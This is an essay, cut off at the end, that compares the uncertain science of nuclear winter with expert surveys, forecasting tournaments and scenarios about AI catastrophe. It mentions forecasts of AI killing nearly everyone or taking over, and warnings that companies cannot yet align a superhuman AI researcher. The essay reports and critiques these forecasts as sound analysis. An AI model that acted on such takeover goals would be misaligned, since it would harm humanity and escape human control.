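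TTAPS also modeled a war of only 100 megatons and found that it too would cause a nuclear winter. Many readers took this to mean 100 bombs on 100 cities. Martin points out that the scenario used 1,000 bombs, which burned an enormous number of conveniently sized cities. A more realistic 100-megaton attack would have burned far fewer cities and probably caused little cooling, according to the models of the time.

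A single-column model has no winds to bring warm air from the sea. Robock, Xia and colleagues (2023) explain in *How fear of nuclear winter has helped save the world, so far* that it was meant to represent the middle of a continent. Three-dimensional models divide the atmosphere into boxes and let air, heat and smoke move between them. Two Soviet scientists, Vladimir Aleksandrov and Georgiy Stenchikov, ran the first such simulation of nuclear winter in 1983. Their model had boxes of 12 degrees by 15 degrees and only two layers of air, and it still showed deep cooling over land. Other groups then found less cooling. By the late 1980s Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, who had worked on the problem since its early days, preferred the term "nuclear autumn", though they did not think they were rejecting the basic idea.

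In better models, rain and the warmth of the oceans weakened the cooling, but snow and sea ice prolonged it by reflecting sunlight, and soot heated by the sun rose further out of reach of the rain. Models from the early 1990s gave average cooling over land of 10 to 20 °C, perhaps half of the TTAPS figure. In 2007 Alan Robock and colleagues ran the first simulations that lasted a decade. With 150 million tonnes of soot, the whole planet cooled by 7 to 8 °C on average and was still 4 °C colder after ten years. This average includes the oceans, so it isn't directly comparable with the 1983 figure for land. The later models did project a far longer winter than TTAPS had, and ten bad years might well harm farming more than a single terrible one.

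### From the bombs to the harvest

The chain of causes starts with a war, for which modellers have no measurements. They have to assume how many weapons each side uses and whether it aims at cities or at isolated missile silos, which have much less around them to burn. Martin remarks that a cynic might think the TTAPS scenarios were chosen because they all produced enough smoke.

The evidence about fire is better but old. Hiroshima burned in a firestorm, a mass fire that draws in wind from every side and consumes nearly everything inside it, but Nagasaki did not. Modern cities contain more plastic and follow stricter fire codes. Blast can blow out flames or bury fuel under rubble, but it can break gas pipes too. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a study that the US Congress ordered, warns that historical urban fires may be poor guides for these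 reasons.

Researchers can burn wood, asphalt or plastic and weigh the soot each produces, but a burning city contains a mixture of all of these, and nobody knows the proportions well. The colour of the smoke matters as much as its weight, because black carbon absorbs sunlight far better than the paler organic particles that come with it.

The smoke then has to rise. The fire's heat carries it up at first, and rain removes some of it on the way. If enough smoke gets high enough, sunlight warms the black particles and the air around them, and the plume keeps climbing. Scientists have observed this over forest fires, but they depend on models for burning cities, and the National Academies committee called the removal of particles by rain "a major unknown".

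The spread of smoke and the resulting cooling are the best-supported steps. Satellites have tracked volcanic clouds and wildfire smoke around the world, and thermometers recorded the cooling after large eruptions. The climate models are similar to ones that have forecast warming fairly well. But a nuclear war might put far more dark material into the stratosphere than any of these events, so even for these steps, modellers are extrapolating well beyond the conditions in which their models have been tested.

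Agronomists know what frost and short seasons do to wheat or rice, but most models of farming and ecosystems deal with gradual warming, and the committee cautioned against simply running them in reverse for sudden cold. Malhotra and Jaworek cite estimates that a regional war could affect more than two billion people and a war between the United States and Russia up to five billion. The death toll also depends on what people do. In 1988 Martin complained that early papers had ignored obvious remedies, such as eating grain instead of feeding it to livestock. The abstract of CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), a lecture by Brian Toon, a member of the original TTAPS group, describes deaths from blast and burns as relatively easy to compute and deaths from environmental change as difficult to predict.

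### Multiplying four uncertain numbers

The middle of this chain is a simple product:

soot in the stratosphere = fuel × share burned × soot yield × share lofted.

The values below are invented, with the middle column chosen to give 5 million tonnes, a figure that matters later. In the low and high columns, each of the four inputs differs from its middle value by a factor of 1.5, which would be quite a small error for a city that nobody has surveyed.

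| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel in the target areas (million tonnes) | 667 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Share of the fuel that burns | 33% | 50% | 75% |
| Share of burned fuel that becomes soot | 1.3% | 2% | 3% |
| Share of soot that reaches the stratosphere | 33% | 50% | 75% |
| Soot in the stratosphere (million tonnes) | 1 | 5 | 25 |

Four errors of a factor of 1.5 in the same direction change the answer by a factor of 1.5⁴, or about 5, so the high estimate is about 25 times the low one. If the errors are independent, though, they will rarely all be in the same direction. Suppose each input has a 95 per cent chance of lying between its low and high values. The combined error then grows with the square root of the number of inputs, so the factor for the product is 1.5 to the power √4, or 2.25. The 95 per cent range is about 2 to 11 million tonnes, which is wide but still informative.

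The errors are probably not independent. A district packed with fuel is more likely to burn completely and to send its smoke high, so an analyst who overestimates the fuel may overestimate the other shares too. Scouras and colleagues note that very intense fires tend to make less smoke, although it is blacker, which offsets some of the error. But even with an accurate fuel estimate, the total drops to half a million tonnes if only 5 per cent of the soot reaches the stratosphere instead of 50 per cent.

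Cooling is less sensitive to the amount of soot than this suggests, at least in a large war. In simulations by Robock's group, 5 million tonnes of soot cooled the planet by about 1.25 °C and 150 million tonnes cooled it by 7 to 8 °C, so thirty times as much soot produced only about six times as much cooling. Once smoke blocks most of the sunlight, adding more makes little difference. An error of a factor of two in the soot estimate therefore matters less for a war between superpowers than for a regional war, where it might make the difference between a poor harvest and a disastrous one.

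### Kuwait, Canada and Hiroshima

In early 1991 Iraqi troops retreating from Kuwait set fire to more than 600 oil wells. Sagan had warned that smoke from such fires might rise high enough to disrupt farming in much of South Asia. The physicist S. Fred Singer, who debated Sagan on American television, expected rain to remove the smoke within days.

Singer was much closer to the truth. Peter Hobbs and Lawrence Radke, who flew through the smoke that spring, reported in *Science* in 1992 that it absorbed three-quarters or more of the sunlight over parts of the Persian Gulf but stayed fairly low and did not last long. There was also less smoke than expected, and it was less black. Sagan wrote in *The Demon-Haunted World* (1995) that the sky had gone dark at noon and the Gulf had cooled by 4 to 6 °C, but he acknowledged that little smoke had reached the stratosphere and that Asia had been spared.

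This does not refute nuclear winter, though critics often treat it as a refutation. The wells were hundreds of separate flames spread over a desert, so they could not produce the single powerful updraught of a city burning in a firestorm. They also made much less soot. At the rate Hobbs and Radke measured, about 3,400 tonnes a day, the fires would have needed four years to produce 5 million tonnes.

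But the failed warning is still evidence against the theory, if only a little, because Sagan would surely have called it support for the theory if the smoke had climbed into the stratosphere. The smoke's failure to climb showed that large amounts of dark smoke don't always lift themselves in sunlight. It also gave people a good reason to trust Sagan's judgement less on lofting, the step where the theory most depends on judgement.

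Forest fires have since provided better evidence that sunlight can loft smoke. In August 2017 fires in western Canada pushed smoke to a height of about 12 kilometres. Pengfei Yu and colleagues, including Toon and Robock, showed in *Science* in 2019 that it then rose to 23 kilometres within two months as the black carbon in it absorbed sunlight. Satellites could detect it for more than eight months. This is strong evidence that lofting, one part of the nuclear winter theory, is real. But the smoke disappeared faster than a standard model predicted, apparently because chemical reactions destroyed its organic particles. There was also far less soot than in the regional war scenario. Yu and colleagues estimated that about 300,000 tonnes of smoke reached the stratosphere and that 2 per cent of it was black carbon. That would be some 6,000 tonnes of soot, roughly an eight-hundredth of the amount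 in the scenario.

The newest evidence on how high the smoke rose comes from Hiroshima. The navigator of the *Enola Gay*, which dropped the bomb, wrote "CLOUD GONE" in the flight log 97 minutes after the explosion. A military memorandum recorded that haze, rather than the curve of the earth, had hidden the cloud, so its top must still have been above the horizon. The aircraft was then about 757 kilometres away at a height of 7.4 kilometres. If light travelled in straight lines, the cloud would have had to be nearly 16 kilometres high to be visible from there. Air bends light downwards, which lets an observer see further, so David Romps and colleagues reconstructed the day's weather to allow for this. They calculated with 95 per cent confidence that the smoke reached at least 11.3 kilometres, as Starr reported in *2 Words in an Overlooked Flight Log Reveal a Chilling Detail* (2026).

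The inference from those two words is ingenious, but it depends heavily on the memorandum being right about the haze. The new minimum height, 11.3 kilometres, is in the upper troposphere, the top of the layer that contains the weather. Over Japan in August the stratosphere usually starts several kilometres higher, so the new minimum doesn't establish the 2023 claim by Robock and colleagues that the Hiroshima firestorm pumped smoke into the stratosphere. It does bring the smoke to about the height from which modern simulations start, and makes it harder to argue that a city fire would leave all its soot near the ground.

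### The India-Pakistan dispute

When research revived in 2007, Toon, Robock and their colleagues studied a smaller war, in which India and Pakistan exploded 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs of 15 kilotons each. Together, the bombs had less than 1 per cent of the explosive power in the world's arsenals. The researchers estimated that the fires would put 5 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere, cooling the planet by about 1.25 °C and reducing rainfall by a tenth. Michael Mills and colleagues, including Toon and Robock, repeated the study in 2014 with another climate model. They found cooling of 1.1 °C in the first year and 1.6 °C at its worst, after about five years.

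In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, an American laboratory that designs nuclear weapons, simulated the same war as Mills with the same climate model and got a very different result. They found modest effects in the first few years and wrote that "none of the simulations produced a nuclear winter effect".

Since the war and the climate model were the same, the disagreement must come from the steps in between. Mills's group began with the soot already high in the atmosphere. Reisner's group simulated a fire, calculated how high its smoke would rise, and found that most of it stayed too low to last. Robock, Toon and Charles Bardeen replied in 2019 that the simulated fire was not typical of those that would occur in densely populated Indian and Pakistani cities. Scouras and colleagues attribute the dispute mainly to differing assumptions about how much fuel there is per square kilometre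 and whether the fires merge into a firestorm.

Toon's group estimates fuel from population density, reasoning that more people own more things that burn, and assumes that each bomb burns 13 square kilometres, as at Hiroshima. Reisner's group uses detailed surveys of combustible material in particular places. Simulating the fire is better in principle than assuming where its smoke ends up. But the result can be no better than the choice of what to burn, and if the simulated neighbourhood is the wrong one, even a careful simulation may mislead more than a rough estimate for the right area.

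A third group, at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, also simulated the fires and published in 2020. Its smoke rose higher and caused more cooling than in the Los Alamos simulation, though the cooling ended sooner than Mills had projected. Robock and colleagues list this study among those that found "very similar results" to their own, while Scouras and colleagues place it between the two sides. The second description seems fairer. The Livermore researchers also varied the fuel to see how the height of the smoke changed. This is probably the most useful work anyone has done in this dispute, because people can survey the fuel in a real city in peacetime.

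### The 2025 National Academies report

Congress asked for an independent review in a defence law for 2021, and the National Academies published it in June 2025. Its committee looked at classified modelling of the smoke from nuclear fires and then reviewed the open research on the whole chain. Radioactive fallout was outside its remit. The committee proposed four baseline scenarios for future studies:

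- a war between major nuclear powers with 2,000 warheads;
- a smaller strategic exchange with 400;
- a regional war with 150;
- a single explosion.

The study assumed that a country would use about half its stockpile and keep the rest in reserve, whereas some earlier studies assumed that every weapon would detonate. Many older studies also assumed tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, which no longer matches existing stockpiles.

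The committee did no modelling of its own and did not connect any of the four scenarios to an outcome. The National Academies report states that uncertainty accumulates along the chain and that, together with the lack of data and tested models, it would "fundamentally constrain the quantification of precise" outcomes. Climate physics was relatively well understood. The largest gaps were at the two ends of the chain, in fires and their emissions and in human behaviour. The committee mainly recommended that several groups run their models on the same inputs and compare the results, as climate scientists have long done.

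Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, observes that the committee mostly avoided saying which of the conflicting studies were more credible. It also didn't prioritize its long list of recommendations, which it called daunting. The uncertainty justifies caution about precise figures but doesn't rule out giving a range, and officials deciding whether to store food need some idea of how bad things could get. In 1979 the Charney panel, with much cruder models than today's, gave a range for the effect of doubled carbon dioxide that served governments for decades. A nuclear-winter range would be far wider and would depend on the scenario, and the committee may have judged that people would quote only its upper end.

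### What governments did with the theory

Nuclear winter gained standing in Washington almost at once. Congress held several hearings, government agencies paid for research, and in 1985 the Defense Department had to send Congress a report on the science and its policy implications. The department accepted that the effects were possible, stressed the uncertainties and concluded that the risk only strengthened the case for preventing nuclear war. It saw no reason to give up deterrence or the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a missile shield. George Keyworth, the White House science adviser, called the report "mostly mush". Congress asked for a fuller report, and the one it received in 1986 reached much the same conclusions.

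Some of the government's own advisers thought the theory mattered much more. In January 1985 J. J. Gertler, an analyst at RAND, argued that a large enough first strike might hurt the attacker as much as the victim, even if nobody fired back. That would make an American threat to use nuclear weapons in defence of Europe less credible. Gertler proposed that the United States avoid striking cities and forests, use smaller weapons, and estimate each explosion's likely effect on America before ordering it. These specific changes followed from the theory, so whether the government adopted them is a good test of whether the theory altered policy.

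By that test it failed. Malhotra and Jaworek read declassified documents and consulted people who had worked on policy. To their knowledge, consequences beyond the immediate aftermath have had "no evident effect" on American policy for using nuclear weapons, though war plans are secret and they could have missed something. They did find other effects. NATO, the Western military alliance, stopped funding research on the effects of nuclear war and arranged conferences that gave sceptics a platform. Officials seem to have taken the theory seriously enough to work against it.

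Mikhail Gorbachev, who led the Soviet Union from 1985, said in an interview published in 2000 that models by Russian and American scientists had been "a great stimulus to us" to act. Reagan had discussed nuclear winter in a February 1985 newspaper interview, comparing it with the summer snow that followed a volcanic eruption in the 1800s. Robock and colleagues cite both leaders as evidence that the theory helped to end the arms race, after which the world's arsenals shrank to less than a sixth of their size.

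Gorbachev's testimony deserves some weight, since he made the decisions. But he was speaking some fifteen years later, and a retired leader may prefer to remember acting on science and conscience rather than on a failing economy. Leon Goure, an American political scientist, told Congress in 1984 that there was no public sign of nuclear winter affecting Soviet military doctrine, though that was before Gorbachev took office. Scouras and colleagues found no definitive evidence that the theory had much influence on the arms cuts. A government that had really accepted Sagan's argument would also have made deeper cuts. Sagan had put the threshold for nuclear winter at somewhere between 500 and 2,000 warheads, and in 2023 there were still more than 12,000, about 4,000 of them deployed.

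The theory had a clearer effect on countries without nuclear weapons. Norway, Mexico and Austria held conferences in 2013 and 2014 on the humanitarian effects of nuclear war, at which Robock and Mills presented their work to diplomats from more than 100 countries. Many of them first learned there that a distant war could starve their own people. In 2017, 122 countries voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined it, so the governments that the projection persuaded were ones that felt threatened by nuclear weapons and had none to give up.

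### Politics on both sides

From the start, critics have accused the nuclear-winter scientists of being political. Sagan and colleagues announced their findings at a Washington conference two months before *Science* published them, and Sagan described them in *Parade*, a Sunday magazine with a circulation of 30 million. A marketing firm helped publicize them. The physicist Edward Teller of Livermore, a leading advocate of American nuclear strength, called Sagan a "propagandizer". Many of the papers end with calls for disarmament, and later funding came partly from groups such as Swedish Physicians against Nuclear Weapons and from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has also funded much AI safety research.

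Martin also found politics in the assumptions scientists chose. A companion paper to TTAPS, by the ecologist Paul Ehrlich and others, applied the cooling over land to the whole globe and raised the possibility of human extinction without explaining how it would happen. As a counterexample, Martin offered Tasmania, a southern hemisphere island with hydroelectric power and many sheep. The critics made such choices too, for instance by comparing soot with volcanic dust, which absorbs much less sunlight. In Martin's view, the proponents thought they only had to show that the worst might happen, while the critics wanted to know what was most likely. Both are reasonable questions, but readers can easily mistake an answer to one for an answer to the other.

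Ross makes the opposite charge, that the weapons laboratories have an interest in finding small effects. The laboratories design the weapons that make a first strike possible, and there is less reason to pay for those weapons if a first strike would ruin the country that launched it. Ross adds that laboratory scientists call the university groups "the nuclear winter community", as though they were a faction, and do not collaborate with them.

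The interest is real, but the laboratories' results don't follow it very closely. In 1984 Livermore researchers "qualitatively confirmed the conclusions" of TTAPS, according to an internal report that Malhotra and Jaworek quote, and in 2020 Livermore found a larger effect than Los Alamos did. Ross's suggestion that laboratory scientists are pursuing a first-strike policy goes well beyond the evidence, which is mostly a few remarks by one of them. Robock and colleagues also overreach when they write that widespread awareness of nuclear winter has kept nuclear states from using their weapons. Malhotra and Jaworek cite research showing that public awareness is very low.

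A UN panel now has to deal with both camps. The General Assembly created it in December 2024 to produce the first UN study of the subject since 1988. China was the only nuclear-armed state to vote in favour, and the United States abstained. The United Nations' *Secretary-General Announces Members of Independent Scientific Panel on Effects of Nuclear War* names 21 members, including Stenchikov, who helped to build the first three-dimensional model, and Manvendra Dubey of Los Alamos, whose remarks Ross criticised. The deputy chair, Masao Tomonaga, is a doctor who survived the bombing of Nagasaki. After the first meeting, in September 2025, he hoped the panel would show that a nuclear war "would annihilate the human race", according to The Nation's *UN Nuclear war panel launched with Hibakusha as deputy chair* (2025). His hope is understandable given what he survived, but it was awkward for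 a deputy chair to favour a conclusion when the inquiry had barely begun.

The panel's chair, the Mexican physicist Ana María Cetto, confirmed in April 2026 that the report would come out in 2027, and Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026) described the work as still under way in November. Stenchikov and Dubey are unlikely to agree on a death toll, but they might agree on how much combustible material there is in a square kilometre of Karachi or Mumbai. That would probably narrow the dispute more than another climate model could.

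## Forecasts and expert surveys of AI risk

People who disagree about nuclear winter can at least go and survey the fuel in a city. People who disagree about whether AI will end in catastrophe have nothing comparable to measure, so much of what AI safety researchers offer governments is a forecast. They use that word for three different things:

- a capability trend, which extends a series of test results into the future;
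- a dated scenario, which describes how events might unfold month by month;
- a stated probability of catastrophe, often called p(doom), which is a person's judgment of how likely AI is to kill or permanently disempower humanity.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, maintains one of the best-known trends in AI capability. It times skilled people on software tasks and uses the results to estimate a model's *time horizon*, the length of task the model can complete with a given reliability, such as 80 per cent. Anyone who extends this trend by a year can check the forecast a year later. Readers of a scenario can likewise check its dates as they pass. Estimates of the probability of extinction by 2100 tend to get the most press attention, but they are much harder to check.

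### What AI researchers told AI Impacts

AI Impacts, a research organisation, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Its 2023 survey reached 2,778 people who had published in leading venues. In one question, quoted in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), AI Impacts asked how likely they thought it was that AI would eventually cause human extinction or some "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median answer among the 1,321 people who responded to it was 5 per cent. The mean was higher, at 16.2 per cent, because a minority gave very large figures. AI Impacts asked about extinction in several ways, and *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that 37.8 to 51.4 per cent of respondents, depending on the version, saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

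Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes various headlines reporting a 5 per cent chance that AI could wipe out humanity. But the survey question also covered outcomes in which people survive without control over their future, and it specified no date.

The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that the answers also depend heavily on wording. In 2023 the median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. When the question was about automating every occupation, the answer was 2116. A machine that does every task better and more cheaply can presumably do every job, so the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no worked-out view of automation, and they had probably not thought much harder about the risk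 of extinction.

In its *FAQ* on the survey's methods, AI Impacts attributes much of the criticism to misunderstandings. That may be right, but a better sample would only measure opinion more accurately.

Estimates depend heavily on who is asked. The audience at a Harvard event on AI risk gave a mean answer of 50.5 per cent when researchers asked them a similar question before the event began. Individual researchers often answer different questions. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, who put the risk of extinction at about 50 per cent without giving a date. It also cites Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who reportedly put it at 70 per cent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

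### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute made a more careful attempt with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports 169 participants, of whom 89 were experts on particular dangers and 80 were *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. They forecast and argued in four stages, with incentives to be accurate and to write explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

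Forecasts of extinction by 2100 can't be checked in time to reward the forecasters, so the organisers rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts. This encourages accuracy if careful thought brings participants closer to the truth, but if they share a bias, it rewards forecasts that reflect that bias.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, called the XPT the best-executed exercise of its kind, although they are among the severest critics of such numbers. They give these estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100:

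| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

The median AI expert thought extinction about eight times as likely as the median superforecaster did. Months of discussion hardly narrowed the gap. Participants could earn money by persuading others, but the organisers reported that few participants changed their minds.

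### How the short-range questions turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had been answered by events. Four concerned AI: three standard tests of language models and the question of when AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities that each group had given to what actually happened:

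| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by much more. But the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, which doesn't support trusting the experts' 3 per cent for extinction over the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent. Experts also expected faster progress in climate technology than superforecasters did, and they were wrong. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram, compared with the superforecasters' $4.50 and an actual cost of $7.50. Experts may simply expect more from the technologies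 they study, which would have made their forecasts more accurate than the superforecasters' for AI and less accurate for hydrogen.

The institute also checked whether the more accurate participants were more or less worried about long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero.

The Forecasting Research Institute's newer project, the *Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), or LEAP, surveys AI scientists, economists, superforecasters and members of the public every month. The April and May 2026 wave defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, beats 90 per cent of professionals on at least 90 per cent of non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert saw an 80 per cent chance that most panellists would agree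 before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming they did, the median date for that agreement was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who were no longer the more cautious group on this question.

When the survey opened, the longest time horizon at 80 per cent reliability was 1.5 hours, and all three groups expected it to reach between 3 and 4 hours by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model, already within that range.

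The largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. In December 2024 AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers, and their median date for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the seven Millennium problems. On the similar question of whether AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium problem by 2040, the top quarter of LEAP's experts gave an 81 per cent chance and the bottom quarter gave 30 per cent (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, admits to having given only a 7 per cent chance by the end of 2027. In Todd's comparison of recent forecasts, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did somewhat better, and the heads of AI companies were slightly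 too optimistic.

### AI 2027 and its revisions

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published the scenario "AI 2027" in April 2025. The writers included Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. In the scenario, AI takes over coding and then AI research during 2027, and each generation of systems helps build a better one until they far exceed human ability. In one of the two endings, AI kills nearly everyone.

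The story was full of figures that readers could check. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, compared them with events:

| Prediction for 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Annualised revenue of $18 billion for the leading company | About $20 billion |
| A valuation of $500 billion for the leading company in June | Reached by October |

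The forecasters estimated that the measured quantities had moved at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and later raised the estimate to 75 per cent. That is a good result for a scenario that many readers thought wildly aggressive. However, the forecasters were grading themselves, and some grades depended on which version of the prediction they used. For example, progress in time horizons was slightly ahead of the path their original model implied, but only two-thirds as fast as their published graph showed, and that graph contained an error.

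Their dates have moved back and forth. In February 2026, the slower pace implied that the rapid takeoff would come between mid-2028 and mid-2030. In April, Kokotajlo moved his median date for the automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little further change. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, meaning roughly an AI that a company would rather keep than a team of the world's best human researchers. It also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

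Their main reason was an investigation by METR, which had spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *前OpenAI研究员改口*, summarised the findings. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had gained points on a combined index of tests about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI itself was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the current speed-up. The forecasters turned this into a multiplier:

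1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7.

AI's help alone would make progress 1.7 times as fast as before. In August, even their most aggressive model implied less than a 4 per cent chance of such a large effect by November.

The forecasters deserve credit for publishing a forecast that could fail so clearly and for saying that it had. But the 1.7 figure depends partly on assumptions, so it is not quite an observed outcome. If the true speed-up is 1.5, the same formula gives 1.4, and METR got values from 1.1 to 2.9 when it changed its assumptions about the difficulty of the tests. METR also concluded that growth in computing power could not explain the acceleration, but the public version of its report omits the evidence for this. Forecasters who move a date by a year or more within nine months may be responding sensibly to new information, but such revisions give little reason to trust the latest date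 to within a year.

The forecast for 2027 also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development, although the forecasters urge companies to slow it. If companies do slow it, nobody will be able to tell whether the full forecast would have come true, a problem with any warning that leads people to prevent the predicted harm. Test scores and revenues published before the slowdown could still be checked against the forecast.

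The same post warns that companies are "not on track to align" a superhuman researcher, meaning to make sure it pursues the goals they intend. This is a separate judgment about what such a system would do, and none of the trends the forecasters extrapolated supports it.

### Scoring a forecast of extinction

Forecasters often compare their records using the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

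Suppose the world reaches 2100 without an AI catastrophe. The two median forecasts in the tournament, rounded to 0.4 and 3 per cent, would score:

- superforecasters: 0.004² = 0.000016
- AI experts: 0.03² = 0.0009

If extinction does not occur, the superforecasters' Brier score will be better than the experts' by less than 0.001. On the Olympiad question, the experts' forecast of 8.6 per cent scored 0.12 better than the superforecasters' 2.3 per cent, a gap about 135 times as large. Someone who initially found the two extinction forecasts equally credible should be only 50.7 per cent confident in the lower one after seeing that extinction did not occur. If it did occur, no one would be alive to calculate the scores, but the experts' would be better, at 0.94 against 0.99.

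We can observe only one world, and most of the time until 2100 is still ahead. We could learn much more about the risk from a hundred separate worlds. If each faced a 3 per cent risk, the chance that all would escape would be about 5 per cent. If each faced a 0.4 per cent risk, it would be 67 per cent.

Forecasts with higher probabilities and shorter deadlines are easier to test. If three years pass without a catastrophe, a forecast of 70 per cent within that time scores 0.49, a very bad score. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano now sees a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. If nothing happens, this warning will look worse, but how much worse depends on the probability attached to "possible". A 5 per cent forecast would score only 0.0025. Pessimists who give high probabilities over short periods can therefore lose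 credibility fairly soon, while those who give small probabilities over many decades have little to lose.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments using these estimates, though not to the estimates as an academic exercise. They argue that in a liberal democracy the state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Officials who act on a probability must therefore be able to explain where it came from, and Narayanan and Kapoor see only three ways to do so.

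An inductive estimate relies on similar past cases. Car insurers, for example, can use data on millions of drivers. Forecasters of human extinction from AI have tried using animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people, but these provide little evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

A deductive estimate comes from a theory of how the event would happen. Nobody has seen an asteroid wipe out humanity, but astronomers can use the thousands of small asteroids they have observed to estimate how often large ones strike, and physicists can estimate how big an impact would ruin the world's harvests. Some AI forecasters have similarly assumed that human-level AI needs about as much computation as a human brain. That assumption is much less certain than the asteroid physics, and it has no bearing on whether people would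 lose control of such an AI.

That leaves subjective judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor read the XPT participants' explanations and found mostly speculation that anyone might offer, such as an AI that accidentally wipes out humanity while cooling the planet to make its computers run faster. They also think the estimates are probably too high, because people who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Under the logarithmic score, a common alternative to the Brier score, a forecaster who says zero and is wrong gets an infinite penalty, so it is safer to err on the high side. People also interpret the numbers differently. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described a 15 per cent chance of doom as techno-optimistic.

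Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's good record on other questions does little to support an unexplained estimate of a small risk. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One reports it exactly, and the other never goes below 1 per cent. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, reliably telling the two apart would take about a hundred million questions with the logarithmic score and about a trillion with the Brier score.

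These numbers are huge partly because only one question in a hundred in the example is about a rare event. On 3,000 independent questions with true probabilities below 1 per cent, the cautious forecaster would expect 30 events and about 15 would occur, which is a noticeable difference. Researchers could run such a test, but they would learn little from it about AI extinction unless skill at forecasting floods or bank failures carries over to forecasting extinction.

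They wrote that anyone who did trust the tournament's numbers should prefer the superforecasters' forecasts, because earlier research had found trained forecasters more accurate than domain experts. The following year's results undermined this advice, showing no overall advantage for the superforecasters and a clear disadvantage on AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that governments should not restrict AI development, and that doing so would probably increase the danger. One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be sure that restrictions are unnecessary. I think this is the best reply. They had written that the burden of proof lies with those who want to limit freedom, which is a reasonable political principle but not evidence about the size of the risk.

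Other critics defended the use of numbers. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at the forecasting website Metaculus, argues that probabilities make people accountable, because others can see who is regularly right about AI progress. The argument holds for forecasts of progress, and Narayanan and Kapoor also support forecasting milestones, but the Brier example shows why it fails for extinction. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, accepts that expert guesses may be the best evidence available and recommends ways of expressing uncertainty besides a single probability. Even the tournament's quartiles, such as 0.25 and 12 per cent, are more informative than a median of 3 per cent, because they show officials how little the experts agree.

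The blog Planned Obsolescence was more sympathetic. Its author is very worried about AI but agrees that policy should normally rest on established science, since looser standards would be more likely to produce vaccine bans than good AI rules. However, the author worries that science will be too slow. For example, METR ran a randomised trial in which early-2025 AI tools seemed to slow programmers down, but its attempt to test late-2025 tools failed because programmers didn't want to risk having to work without AI.

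### From capability to harm

Forecasters who foresaw the rise of AI often ask for more trust when they warn about its dangers. Whether they deserve it depends on how the two predictions are connected. A simple way to write the risk is

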